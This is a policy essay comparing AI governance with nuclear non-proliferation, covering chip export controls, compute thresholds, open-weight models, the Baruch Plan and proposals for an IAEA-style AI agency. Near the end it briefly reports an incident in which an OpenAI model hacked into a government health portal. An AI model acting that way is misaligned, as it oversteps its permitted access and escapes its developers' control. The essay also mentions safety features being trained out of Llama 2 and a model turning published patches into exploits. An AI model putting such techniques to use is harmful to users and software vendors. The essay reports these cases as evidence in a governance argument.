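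AI Frontiers argues that no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium. It cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China, predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up with TSMC and ASML, and notes that better algorithms can partly substitute for chips. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders can't get without them.

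These are good reasons to expect chip controls to weaken, but countries evaded nuclear controls too. Enriching uranium is harder than finding the ore, which many countries have, yet Pakistan and North Korea both managed it despite export controls, with help from illicit suppliers. Nuclear controls still made bombs slower and more expensive to get. AI Frontiers accepts that chip controls can also gain time, so the main disagreement is over how much.

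### Chips as centrifuges

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. In AI, factories make chips and data centres use them to train models, which may fall below or above some level of ability. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor.

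The paper points out that the parallel between chips and uranium isn't exact. A chip processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium, so a data centre is more like an enrichment plant than a stock of uranium. This limits what inspectors can learn by counting chips. Material accounts exist to reveal when uranium is missing from the civilian stock, so an inspector who finds every declared kilogram in place knows that none of it went into a weapon. Chips that have trained a dangerous model are still in their racks afterwards, ready for ordinary work, so finding them all in place shows only that nobody moved them.

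The inspector would need records of the computations to find out what the chips did, but many data centres run large amounts of unrelated work for customers who have a right to privacy. Nuclear inspectors also have an easier task because civilian and military work can be separated. Klyman and Piliero observe that a country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so an agreement can allow the power stations and ban the other two activities. A model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help someone else make a nerve agent, so AI training can't be divided in this way.

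Chips are also harder to intercept because they aren't radioactive. Radiation helps officials detect uranium and plutonium at ports and helps inspectors check what a container holds. Sastry and colleagues suggest registering each chip and tracking it from factory to data centre, much as officials track uranium with serial numbers and tamper-proof seals. This would work best for large clusters, which contain thousands of chips. Someone smuggling a few suitcases of chips would be much harder to stop, though supplying a frontier developer this way would take a very large number of suitcases.

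### What governments can withhold, count or take back

The case for controlling chips depends on how they compare with the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient by how easily someone can measure it and keep others from using it. The table follows their reasoning and also covers whether each ingredient can be recalled.

| Ingredient | Can its holder withhold it? | Can officials count it? | Can anyone take it back? |
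| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas | Yes, until publication or a leak | Barely | No |
| Tacit skill | Partly | Poorly | No, but it fades without practice |
| Model weights | Yes, until publication or theft | Not once copies circulate | Only if the developer has every copy |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, by seizure or by cutting off rented access |

Removing a paper from the internet does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. They add that a ban on information tends to restrict people who obey the law but not foreigners or criminals. This is less of a problem for chips, because a criminal who ignores a ban still has to find a supplier.

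Skill is harder to copy than a paper, which is why MacKenzie and Spinardi thought nuclear weapons could be uninvented. A government can refuse a visa or restrict what a foreign national works on, but people in free countries can generally change jobs and talk to each other, and few would want to stop them. Skill is also hard to measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields. Skilled people can also withhold their work. Google gave up a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, after its employees protested. But the need for skill protects the public from the spread of AI only where a newcomer has to train a model, because using a downloaded one takes much less skill.

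Chips rate best in the table, though they are harder to take back than it suggests. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, but recovering hardware from another country requires that country's cooperation, which a government can't expect from a rival. Chips do wear out and become obsolete, and an embargo can deny their owner spare parts and newer chips. Export controls therefore keep some of their force after a chip is sold, but not after a model file is published.

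### Why model weights have no nuclear counterpart

Sastry and colleagues rate trained models as "medium" for excludability. That is a reasonable average across both weights kept on a company's own servers and weights that anyone can download.

Nuclear history has no equivalent of published weights. A bomb design is only a set of instructions, and whoever steals it still has to obtain the material, build the plants and learn the craft. A warhead is a finished product, but a state that gives one away has one fewer, and the recipient can't copy it. Weights are a finished product that people can copy at almost no cost. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and the owner may not notice that it was made.

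Publishing weights therefore undoes much of what chip controls achieve. Sastry and colleagues conclude that a person with moderate knowledge of machine learning could use published weights to bypass the training requirement entirely. They cite a 2023 experiment with Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. Meta had spent heavily on safety testing, but researchers trained away the model's safety features with one graphics processor and $200. The altered model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

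Weights need chips to run on, so hardware still limits how much anyone can do with a copied model. One copy might need a single server, but a company that wants to run a hundred thousand copies at once needs a data centre, which a government can see and disconnect. This protects people from harms that require scale, such as automated hacking by many copies at once, but does little about harms that take only a few good answers. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a future biological model that could identify a new pathogen with very little computing.

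Capable models can also run on increasingly modest hardware. *Open-weight models*, a collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year or less. Governments could hardly register every gaming computer, and Sastry and colleagues want to exempt consumer hardware.

### A fixed quantity of plutonium and a falling quantity of compute

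Nuclear inspectors use a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which they can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives it as 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope bomb-makers need. The IAEA uses the unit to decide how often to inspect a plant, so that nobody can divert that much between visits.

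The number is less scientific than it looks. It allows for losses in manufacturing, and Moore warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. It also isn't the minimum needed for a bomb, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, which would put plutonium at 1 kilogram. Moore explains that halving the plutonium figure would require roughly twice as many inspections from an agency that is short of money, so member states treat any change as political.

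But the amount of material these critics are arguing about stays roughly constant. The uranium figures date from the IAEA's first safeguards glossary in 1980, and a bomb still needs kilograms of material. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls every year, as researchers find better designs, data and training methods. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen by two-thirds each year from 8 kilograms, a seventh of a gram would have been enough after a decade, and inspectors could not have kept track of it.

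Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations today, and that the law controls every training run above 10²⁵. Above that same threshold, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Today the capability needs 50 times that much compute. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will need 5 × 10²⁶ / *gᵗ* operations after *t* years. It reaches the threshold when *gᵗ* = 50, so *t* = ln(50)/ln(*g*).

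| Fall in compute needed | Factor per year | Years until the capability slips under the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves every 14 months | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Threefold a year | 3 | 3.6 |
| Halves every 5 months | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Sixfold a year | 6 | 2.2 |

The threefold rate is rounded from an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. They examined language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval alone, the answer ranges from about two and a half years to more than six and a half. They measured performance by how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to whether it can plan a cyberattack.

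Sixfold is a round figure for faster estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, used results from many tests to place models on a common scale of ability. It found faster gains than earlier work had, though the results were broadly consistent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that many of the gains appear only in very large training runs, so progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed. A group that can afford only a small run may therefore have to wait longer than the table suggests.

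Recent models show how unreliable a single starting figure can be. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and scores it 147.4 on its index of ability. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 1/86 as many as Grok 4 and already below the threshold in the example.

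These figures don't establish an eighty-sixfold improvement in half a year, because Epoch AI marks the compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative and the uncertainty in both scores is far larger than the gap between them. Grok 4 also seems to have used much more compute than its score required. In the same month, the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen model that scored 145.8 with about a hundredth of the compute. The comparison reflects differences between developers more than a yearly rate of improvement, but those differences also make it hard to set a threshold. If a regulator bases it on one training run that used far more compute than necessary, a more efficient competitor may already fall below it.

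Sastry and colleagues anticipate much of this problem. They distinguish the compute needed for a particular ability, which falls over time, from the compute needed to build the best model of the day, which has been rising. A fixed threshold can therefore cover the most advanced developers for years, even as older abilities come to require less compute than the threshold. This works for a government that mainly fears what the next model will be able to do, but not for one that fears anyone having a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen.

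Regulators can lower the threshold, and the EU's law allows for adjustments. Each cut covers more companies and eventually universities, which adds paperwork and intrudes further into ordinary computing. Regulators can also set separate thresholds for particular dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even the lower threshold might have missed AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. AlphaFold 2 shows that a specialised system can be very capable without much compute, though it is not a weapon.

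Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may affect when an ability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. A threshold gives a government two to seven years to prepare, according to the figures in the table. The government also has to be able to stop people from publishing or stealing the weights during that time, because a single copy ends the delay for everyone with the hardware to run it.

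### How long a recall would last

Open-weight models usually catch up with closed ones quickly. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference was 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro passed that score. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the estimated lag had grown slightly, from about three months in October 2025.

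Four months probably understates how far open models lag in some of the abilities that governments worry about. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap on Epoch AI's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The newsletter also criticises the index for relying on simple, standardised set-ups, whereas programmers use models inside tools built for them.

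The lag limits what a government can achieve by forcing a company to withdraw a model, as Washington did with Anthropic in June 2026. If an open-weight developer matches the withdrawn model's abilities four to seven months after its release, the order will have delayed access to those abilities by four to seven months at most, and no later order could recall the copies of the open-weight version that people have downloaded.

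An experiment that Epoch AI published in late October 2026 shows an AI ability that can no longer be taken back. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, so browser makers will have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on people's computers. This remedy is practical and doesn't depend on any government's control of chips or models.

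The lag also depends on some companies choosing to publish their models, and they could stop if publishing became less profitable or if their governments forbade it. Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which made most of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data for early 2026, are all Chinese, so an American ban on open weights would not apply to them. An effective ban would need China's agreement and would have to come before a dangerous release. Other countries would have reasons to object, since open weights let companies and universities run capable models without depending on a few American suppliers. Hatz also notes that controls run by a club of advanced states risk dividing the world into haves and have-nots, a criticism people already make of the nuclear regime.

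### Selling chips to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia first responded by designing slower chips that fell just within the limits, including the H800. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Washington had banned sales of the H800 to China by then, but Nvidia's sales before October 2023 were legal. Sastry and colleagues describe this kind of substitution, in which a developer who can't get the best chips finds better ways to use lesser ones. They also list smuggling and renting computing power abroad as ways around the rules.

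In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the American government. The H200 is much stronger than the chips Nvidia had designed for China. Amodei objected at Davos the next month, comparing chips with nuclear weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he uses the comparison against the argument that America wins if the world runs on American technology. He likens selling chips on those grounds to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

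The comparison is an effective reply to that argument, because who made a product doesn't matter much if the customer can use it to threaten the seller. But it describes chips poorly. A nuclear weapon has one use and works on delivery, whereas a chip has thousands of uses, and producing a powerful model takes many chips, skilled staff and months of work. China, unlike North Korea, also already has capable AI companies and chipmakers of its own. The comparison that Sastry and colleagues make would fit better. In it, the United States would be selling centrifuges to a rival that owns some and wants more. Many people would still oppose the sale, but they would have to argue about how many centrifuges were being sold, how good they were and how soon the rival could build its own.

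Nvidia rejects the nuclear comparison. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that its chips are general commercial products, that Chinese companies can turn to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and that the United States is better off if Chinese developers keep building on American hardware and software. Sastry and colleagues partly agreed in 2024. They warned that denying chips to China gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American parts, which would eventually leave Washington with less control, but they also thought building one would be extremely difficult. Amodei's case depends on that difficulty, because he expects the decisive years for AI to come before China can make the best chips in large numbers. Huang and Amodei both have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

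The Commerce Department put the new policy into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed it would refuse applications to sell chips like the H200 to China, but now it would consider them case by case. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on the number of chips relative to American sales. The department kept the presumption of refusal for Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. Chinese officials, meanwhile, discouraged companies from buying the H200, partly to protect domestic chipmakers. Governments often protect domestic industries, but one would be unlikely to turn down nuclear weapons for that reason.

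Five months later the US government used export law against Anthropic's models. It had loosened its control of hardware, which officials can count and embargo, and tightened its control of finished models. It can keep those models from foreigners only as long as nobody steals the weights or publishes an equally good model.

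## International control, from the Baruch Plan to an IAEA for AI

With export controls, one country decides what others may have, and the controls work only while that country leads. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with an atomic bomb, made a far more ambitious offer to hand the dangerous parts of the technology to an international body. Most people who want an international agency for AI cite the IAEA, which governments founded eleven years later with much weaker powers. The designers of the 1946 plan had considered and rejected the method the IAEA now uses.

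### The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, for an American policy on the international control of atomic energy. Acheson realised the committee needed people with more time and technical skill, so it took on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and sold electricity. Three of the others came from large companies, and the fourth was Oppenheimer, who wrote most of the report. The US State Department published it in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

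The consultants thought that if countries ran their own nuclear plants, the obvious safeguard of sending inspectors to check that nobody made bombs would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended. Governments would still fear each other's plants however often inspectors visited, and good scientists would not want to spend their careers inspecting them.

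*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would take over the dangerous work of mining uranium and producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody would be allowed to make weapons. Governments and companies could carry out the safe activities under licence, including medical uses, small research reactors and perhaps some power stations. The power stations would burn "denatured" fuel, altered to make it hard to explode. Comments published with the report warned that denaturing alone would not ensure safety. This caution was justified, since in 1962 American scientists set off a bomb made from a grade of plutonium that many people had considered unsuitable for weapons.

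International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. An inspector who finds an enrichment plant learns very little if countries may own them, but if only the Authority may, any other plant is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, so no country would have a lawful reason to mine them. It would spread its plants around the world, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would alert everybody else and gain no monopoly.

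The plan depended on the physical fact that nobody could make large amounts of fissile material without uranium. The consultants conceded in their report that the problem would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come "from clay or iron". They also considered giving the Authority a monopoly on everything nuclear, but decided against it because it would disrupt so much ordinary industry that countries might never agree.

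Oppenheimer and his colleagues proposed that the United States give up its lead in stages, releasing secret information as the Authority needed it. The country would keep its bombs in the meantime, and the report did not set a date for it to stop making them.

### What Baruch changed and why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the delegates on 14 June that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". He kept the Authority but added automatic penalties for violations, which went much further than the consultants had recommended (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The permanent members of the Security Council could not veto these penalties. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that the speech was warmly received but that delegates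 privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson also disliked the clause. He thought that punishing a great power would mean war with or without a veto, so the clause would only give the Soviet Union a reason to refuse.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and then discuss how to check compliance. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to scrap those bombs before anyone could verify that other countries were not building their own.

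Gromyko rejected Baruch's plan at a closed meeting on 24 July. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which takes the Soviet side, explains that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States commanded the majority. The United States did have a majority in the final vote on 30 December, when ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission could only send its report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan never took effect.

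A fairer offer might also have failed. Ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Soviet documents in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable.

### The lessons for AI and China's reported reaction

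Hatz summarises a 2021 study of the plan by Zaidi and Dafoe. They argue that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb made great powers seriously discuss ideas that would normally have sounded naive, including a country giving up its nuclear monopoly. Proposing something similar for AI is therefore not absurd. But support for these ideas fell as the Cold War began, governments worried about their sovereignty, and secrecy and domestic politics got in the way. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that the record may be biased.

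Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also as summarized by Hatz, draw a narrower lesson from the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan. The Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, so a rival should not be expected to consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

China may have had the same suspicion when American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* compares China's reaction to the Soviet one, saying that both countries saw an American proposal as an attempt to consolidate a technological advantage. The article spends only one sentence on this and quotes no Chinese official, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks.

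The suspicion would be reasonable, though, if everyone had to slow down equally. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both sides agree to work at half speed. The Chinese companies would then need a year to reach the Americans' current level, so the lead in time would double even though the gap in ability stayed the same. A slowdown that bound only the leader would shrink the lead, so Washington would be less likely to accept it. China's position also differs from the Soviet Union's in 1946, because China already has strong models and would not be promising to give up something it had never built.

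### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA runs no mines or enrichment plants. It checks what governments and companies do with theirs, in four steps.

1. Declaration. A state signs a safeguards agreement and reports all its nuclear material, where it is, and how each plant is designed.
2. Material accounts. Plant operators measure what enters and leaves, and take stock, usually once a year. A national office passes the figures to the agency.
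3. Inspection. Inspectors compare the books with what is in the plant. They weigh containers, take samples, check seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that can reveal undeclared work.
4. Referral. If the agency cannot resolve a problem, its 35-member Board of Governors can declare that the state has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council.

In these accounts, the material unaccounted for is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 395 and finishes with 103, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap may come from measurement error rather than theft. An error of 1% on the 400 kilograms received could put the figures out by 4 kilograms even if nobody had stolen anything. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year, the same percentage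 error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Inspectors at large plants therefore rely on cameras and seals as well as the accounts.

North Korea went through all four steps. In 1992 it declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation. Inspectors' samples indicated several operations. North Korea refused to let them visit two sites that might have resolved the discrepancy, and in April 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, which China opposed. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught North Korea, but the process failed at the Security Council, the one step that Baruch had wanted to protect from the veto.

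Iraq exposed a different weakness. In the 1980s, inspectors visited the plants Iraq had declared while it built a weapons programme elsewhere, some of it in other buildings on the same site. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but states may decline to sign it. Afina and Lewis (2023), who criticise the idea of an IAEA for AI in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, nonetheless call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq as the exception. They credit the agency with finding several violations and helping to reverse most of them.

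### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most states accept IAEA inspections because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its five recognised nuclear powers, which all exploded a device before 1967, promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy and get a promise of help with it, and the nuclear powers agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

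Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the treaty's success to its timing. By the 1960s the two superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like and see a benefit in holding back together.

The treaty also shows the limits of their lesson from 1946. It openly locks in the advantage of five countries, yet about 190 states joined it. Many of them had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, or had an ally to protect them, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build one either. India, which could expect to build a bomb and had no such ally, refused to sign, called the treaty discriminatory, and tested a device in 1974. An unequal agreement is therefore likely to fail with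 a rival that expects to catch up, but it can succeed with countries that get something they want in return.

For AI, China resembles the Soviet Union of 1946 much more than it resembles a typical member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most other countries are closer to the typical member and might accept inspection in return for access to the technology. Hatz describes one such exchange, "NPT+", proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A limited number of countries would have advanced AI, follow rules on how they used it, and share the benefits with the rest.

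### What the proposals would copy

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence. Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Altman had already cited the agency as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate that May. Other proposals borrow different parts of the agency, and some borrow only its name or reputation.

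| Who | What they would copy from the IAEA | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) | Inspections and safety standards | It would cover only projects above a threshold of ability or compute, and could restrict how companies deploy a model |
| Guterres (2023) | An agency similar to the IAEA | Little detail on its powers |
| Guterres (2026) | Common standards and independent monitoring | No inspectorate named |
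| Hassabis (2025) | Monitoring of unsafe projects | A joint research centre alongside it, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN |
| Ivonne A-Baki (2026) | Nothing specific | Agreement between the United States and China |

The OpenAI proposal would create a stronger body than the IAEA. The IAEA can report that a state has broken its promises, but it cannot shut down a power station, and its safety standards are mostly advice. An agency that could limit the use of a model would be closer to the licensing authority proposed in 1946. The proposal leaves out the IAEA's other job, promoting nuclear technology, which made many poorer countries want to join.

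Guterres has become more cautious about institutions as his alarm about AI has grown. By September 2025 the UN had set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, according to UN News (2025). When the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, he asked for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" and a global fund to give poorer countries skills, data and affordable computing, according to AFP's *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026). The fund would be the closest equivalent to the IAEA's technical aid. In November he wanted governments to agree by the next year on a framework with credible independent monitoring, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*.

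Some reports make UN Secretary-General António Guterres sound more specific than he was. Realnoe Vremya's headline, *Генсек ООН Гутерриш призвал регулировать ИИ, как ядерное оружие*, says he called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, but the article says only that he compared the dangers of the two in his September speech to the General Assembly and asked governments to take responsibility for regulation.

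A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated to succeed Guterres, asked for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the story, reports that she warned that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, and urged Washington and Beijing to cooperate. She mentions no agency, inspection or treaty. Her comparison is hard to turn into policy because the rules for nuclear weapons let five countries keep them, while she wants humanity to give up nuclear weapons. Another candidate, Uganda's Olara Otunnu, suggested a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI, according to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*.

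Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA and a candidate for UN secretary-general, is among the sceptics. He said at a debate in July 2026 that the "diffuse way in which models are developed" would make an IAEA for AI difficult, as Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* reports. He preferred a platform where everyone would work out rules of behaviour together. In an interview that month, published as RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he doubted that anyone could govern what happens in Russia, China and the United States at once. He suggested getting minimum guarantees from the leading companies, much as his agency works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

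Grossi knows better than almost anyone what inspectors can do, so his doubts carry weight. He was also running for UN secretary-general, a post for which the United States can veto candidates, on a reform agenda that observers considered favourable to Trump, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a UN meeting in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. No agency could inspect the leading American developers without US consent, even if the next secretary-general supported inspections.

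### A general-purpose technology in private hands

A common objection to an IAEA for AI is that AI has too many uses. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology, one used across most of an economy, like electricity. They argue that nuclear technology isn't, since nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the technology's most important political use is the bomb. They write that AI might help a country build terrible weapons, but so might having more people with physics doctorates, which nobody regulates like weapons.

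Horowitz and Kahn add that a country's first nuclear weapon transforms its position at once, even if the weapon is old and crude, whereas a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. This would be a problem for inspectors. The IAEA can check whether enough plutonium for one bomb has gone missing, but an AI agency would have no similar threshold at which a harmless model became a strategic weapon. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might create such a threshold, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

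Supporters of an agency can reply that it would cover only the most powerful projects, as Altman, Brockman and Sutskever propose, just as the consultants of 1946 left hospitals free to use radioactive materials. This works as long as the danger comes from a few developers, which Horowitz and Kahn doubt. They argue that if freely available models that trail the leaders are good enough for criminals and for most military purposes, an agency that watches only the leaders will miss them. Their argument is strong for abilities that open models already have, but weaker for new abilities, which an agency could at least examine before others caught up.

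The objection about private ownership is easier to answer. The IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations, in Japan for example. Its agreements bind the state, which requires its companies to cooperate, and an AI agency could work the same way. Homeland Security News Wire argues that nuclear accidents happened even though regulation was simpler when states developed the technology, so neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety. Its example is the "demon core", a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos that killed two physicists in separate accidents in 1945 and 1946. Both men were experimenting by hand with hardly any safety rules. After the second death the laboratory had people work by remote control, which suggests that rules helped.

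Critics also recommend other models. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis suggest releasing AI products in stages after audits, similar to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and creating an international agency to collect evidence, as the UN's climate panel does. The UN's new scientific panel is much closer to their advice than to Altman's. These models are better suited to dealing with faulty products and disputes over evidence than with a government that secretly builds something dangerous, because a standards body generally relies on its members to report honestly.

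### Inspecting software

Afina and Lewis conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI because it is mostly software and, in their view, difficult or impossible to contain, whereas nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can find. Other researchers in Hatz's review add that AI changes quickly, its workings are opaque, and many organisations develop it.

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control, as Hatz reports it, is more hopeful. It concludes that verifying an AI treaty could be about as hard as the verification nuclear inspectors have already managed, if inspectors concentrate on things they can check, above all chips, and governments develop the methods and institutions in advance. Inspectors did not have today's tools when the IAEA opened, and a government that waits for a treaty before funding research on verification will have little to offer when talks begin.

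Hickey, another researcher in Hatz's review, argues that an agreement is easier to check when permitted and forbidden items look different. The example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, whose first stage was much like that of the permitted SS-25. The two governments therefore stationed American inspectors outside the factory at Votkinsk, where they could measure and X-ray what came out. AI developers might similarly build systems so that outsiders can tell permitted ones from restricted ones. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for models that a company can alter after an inspection.

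Inspection also exposes secrets. According to Hatz, Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. AI companies and their governments would have the same worry about inspectors from a rival country.

Most critics infer from these difficulties that AI needs a lighter body than the IAEA. The consultants of 1946 also thought that inspection would not be enough, but they concluded that an international authority should own the dangerous plants. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived that idea for AI, while acknowledging that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent. The inadequacy of inspection could therefore justify either much stronger control or less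 control, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

### The missing Hiroshima

In 1945 everyone could see what an atomic bomb did to a city. Several works in Hatz's review argue that governments have no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential or catastrophic risk from AI, and they worried that such fears were distracting people from the harm it was already doing to minorities and poorer countries.

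The events of 2026 have weakened part of this objection. Homeland Security News Wire cites reports in September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Medicare, an Australian government health portal, after a string of similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. These incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their systems. But they are still far from comparable to Hiroshima, because they killed nobody and don't establish that AI could destroy humanity.

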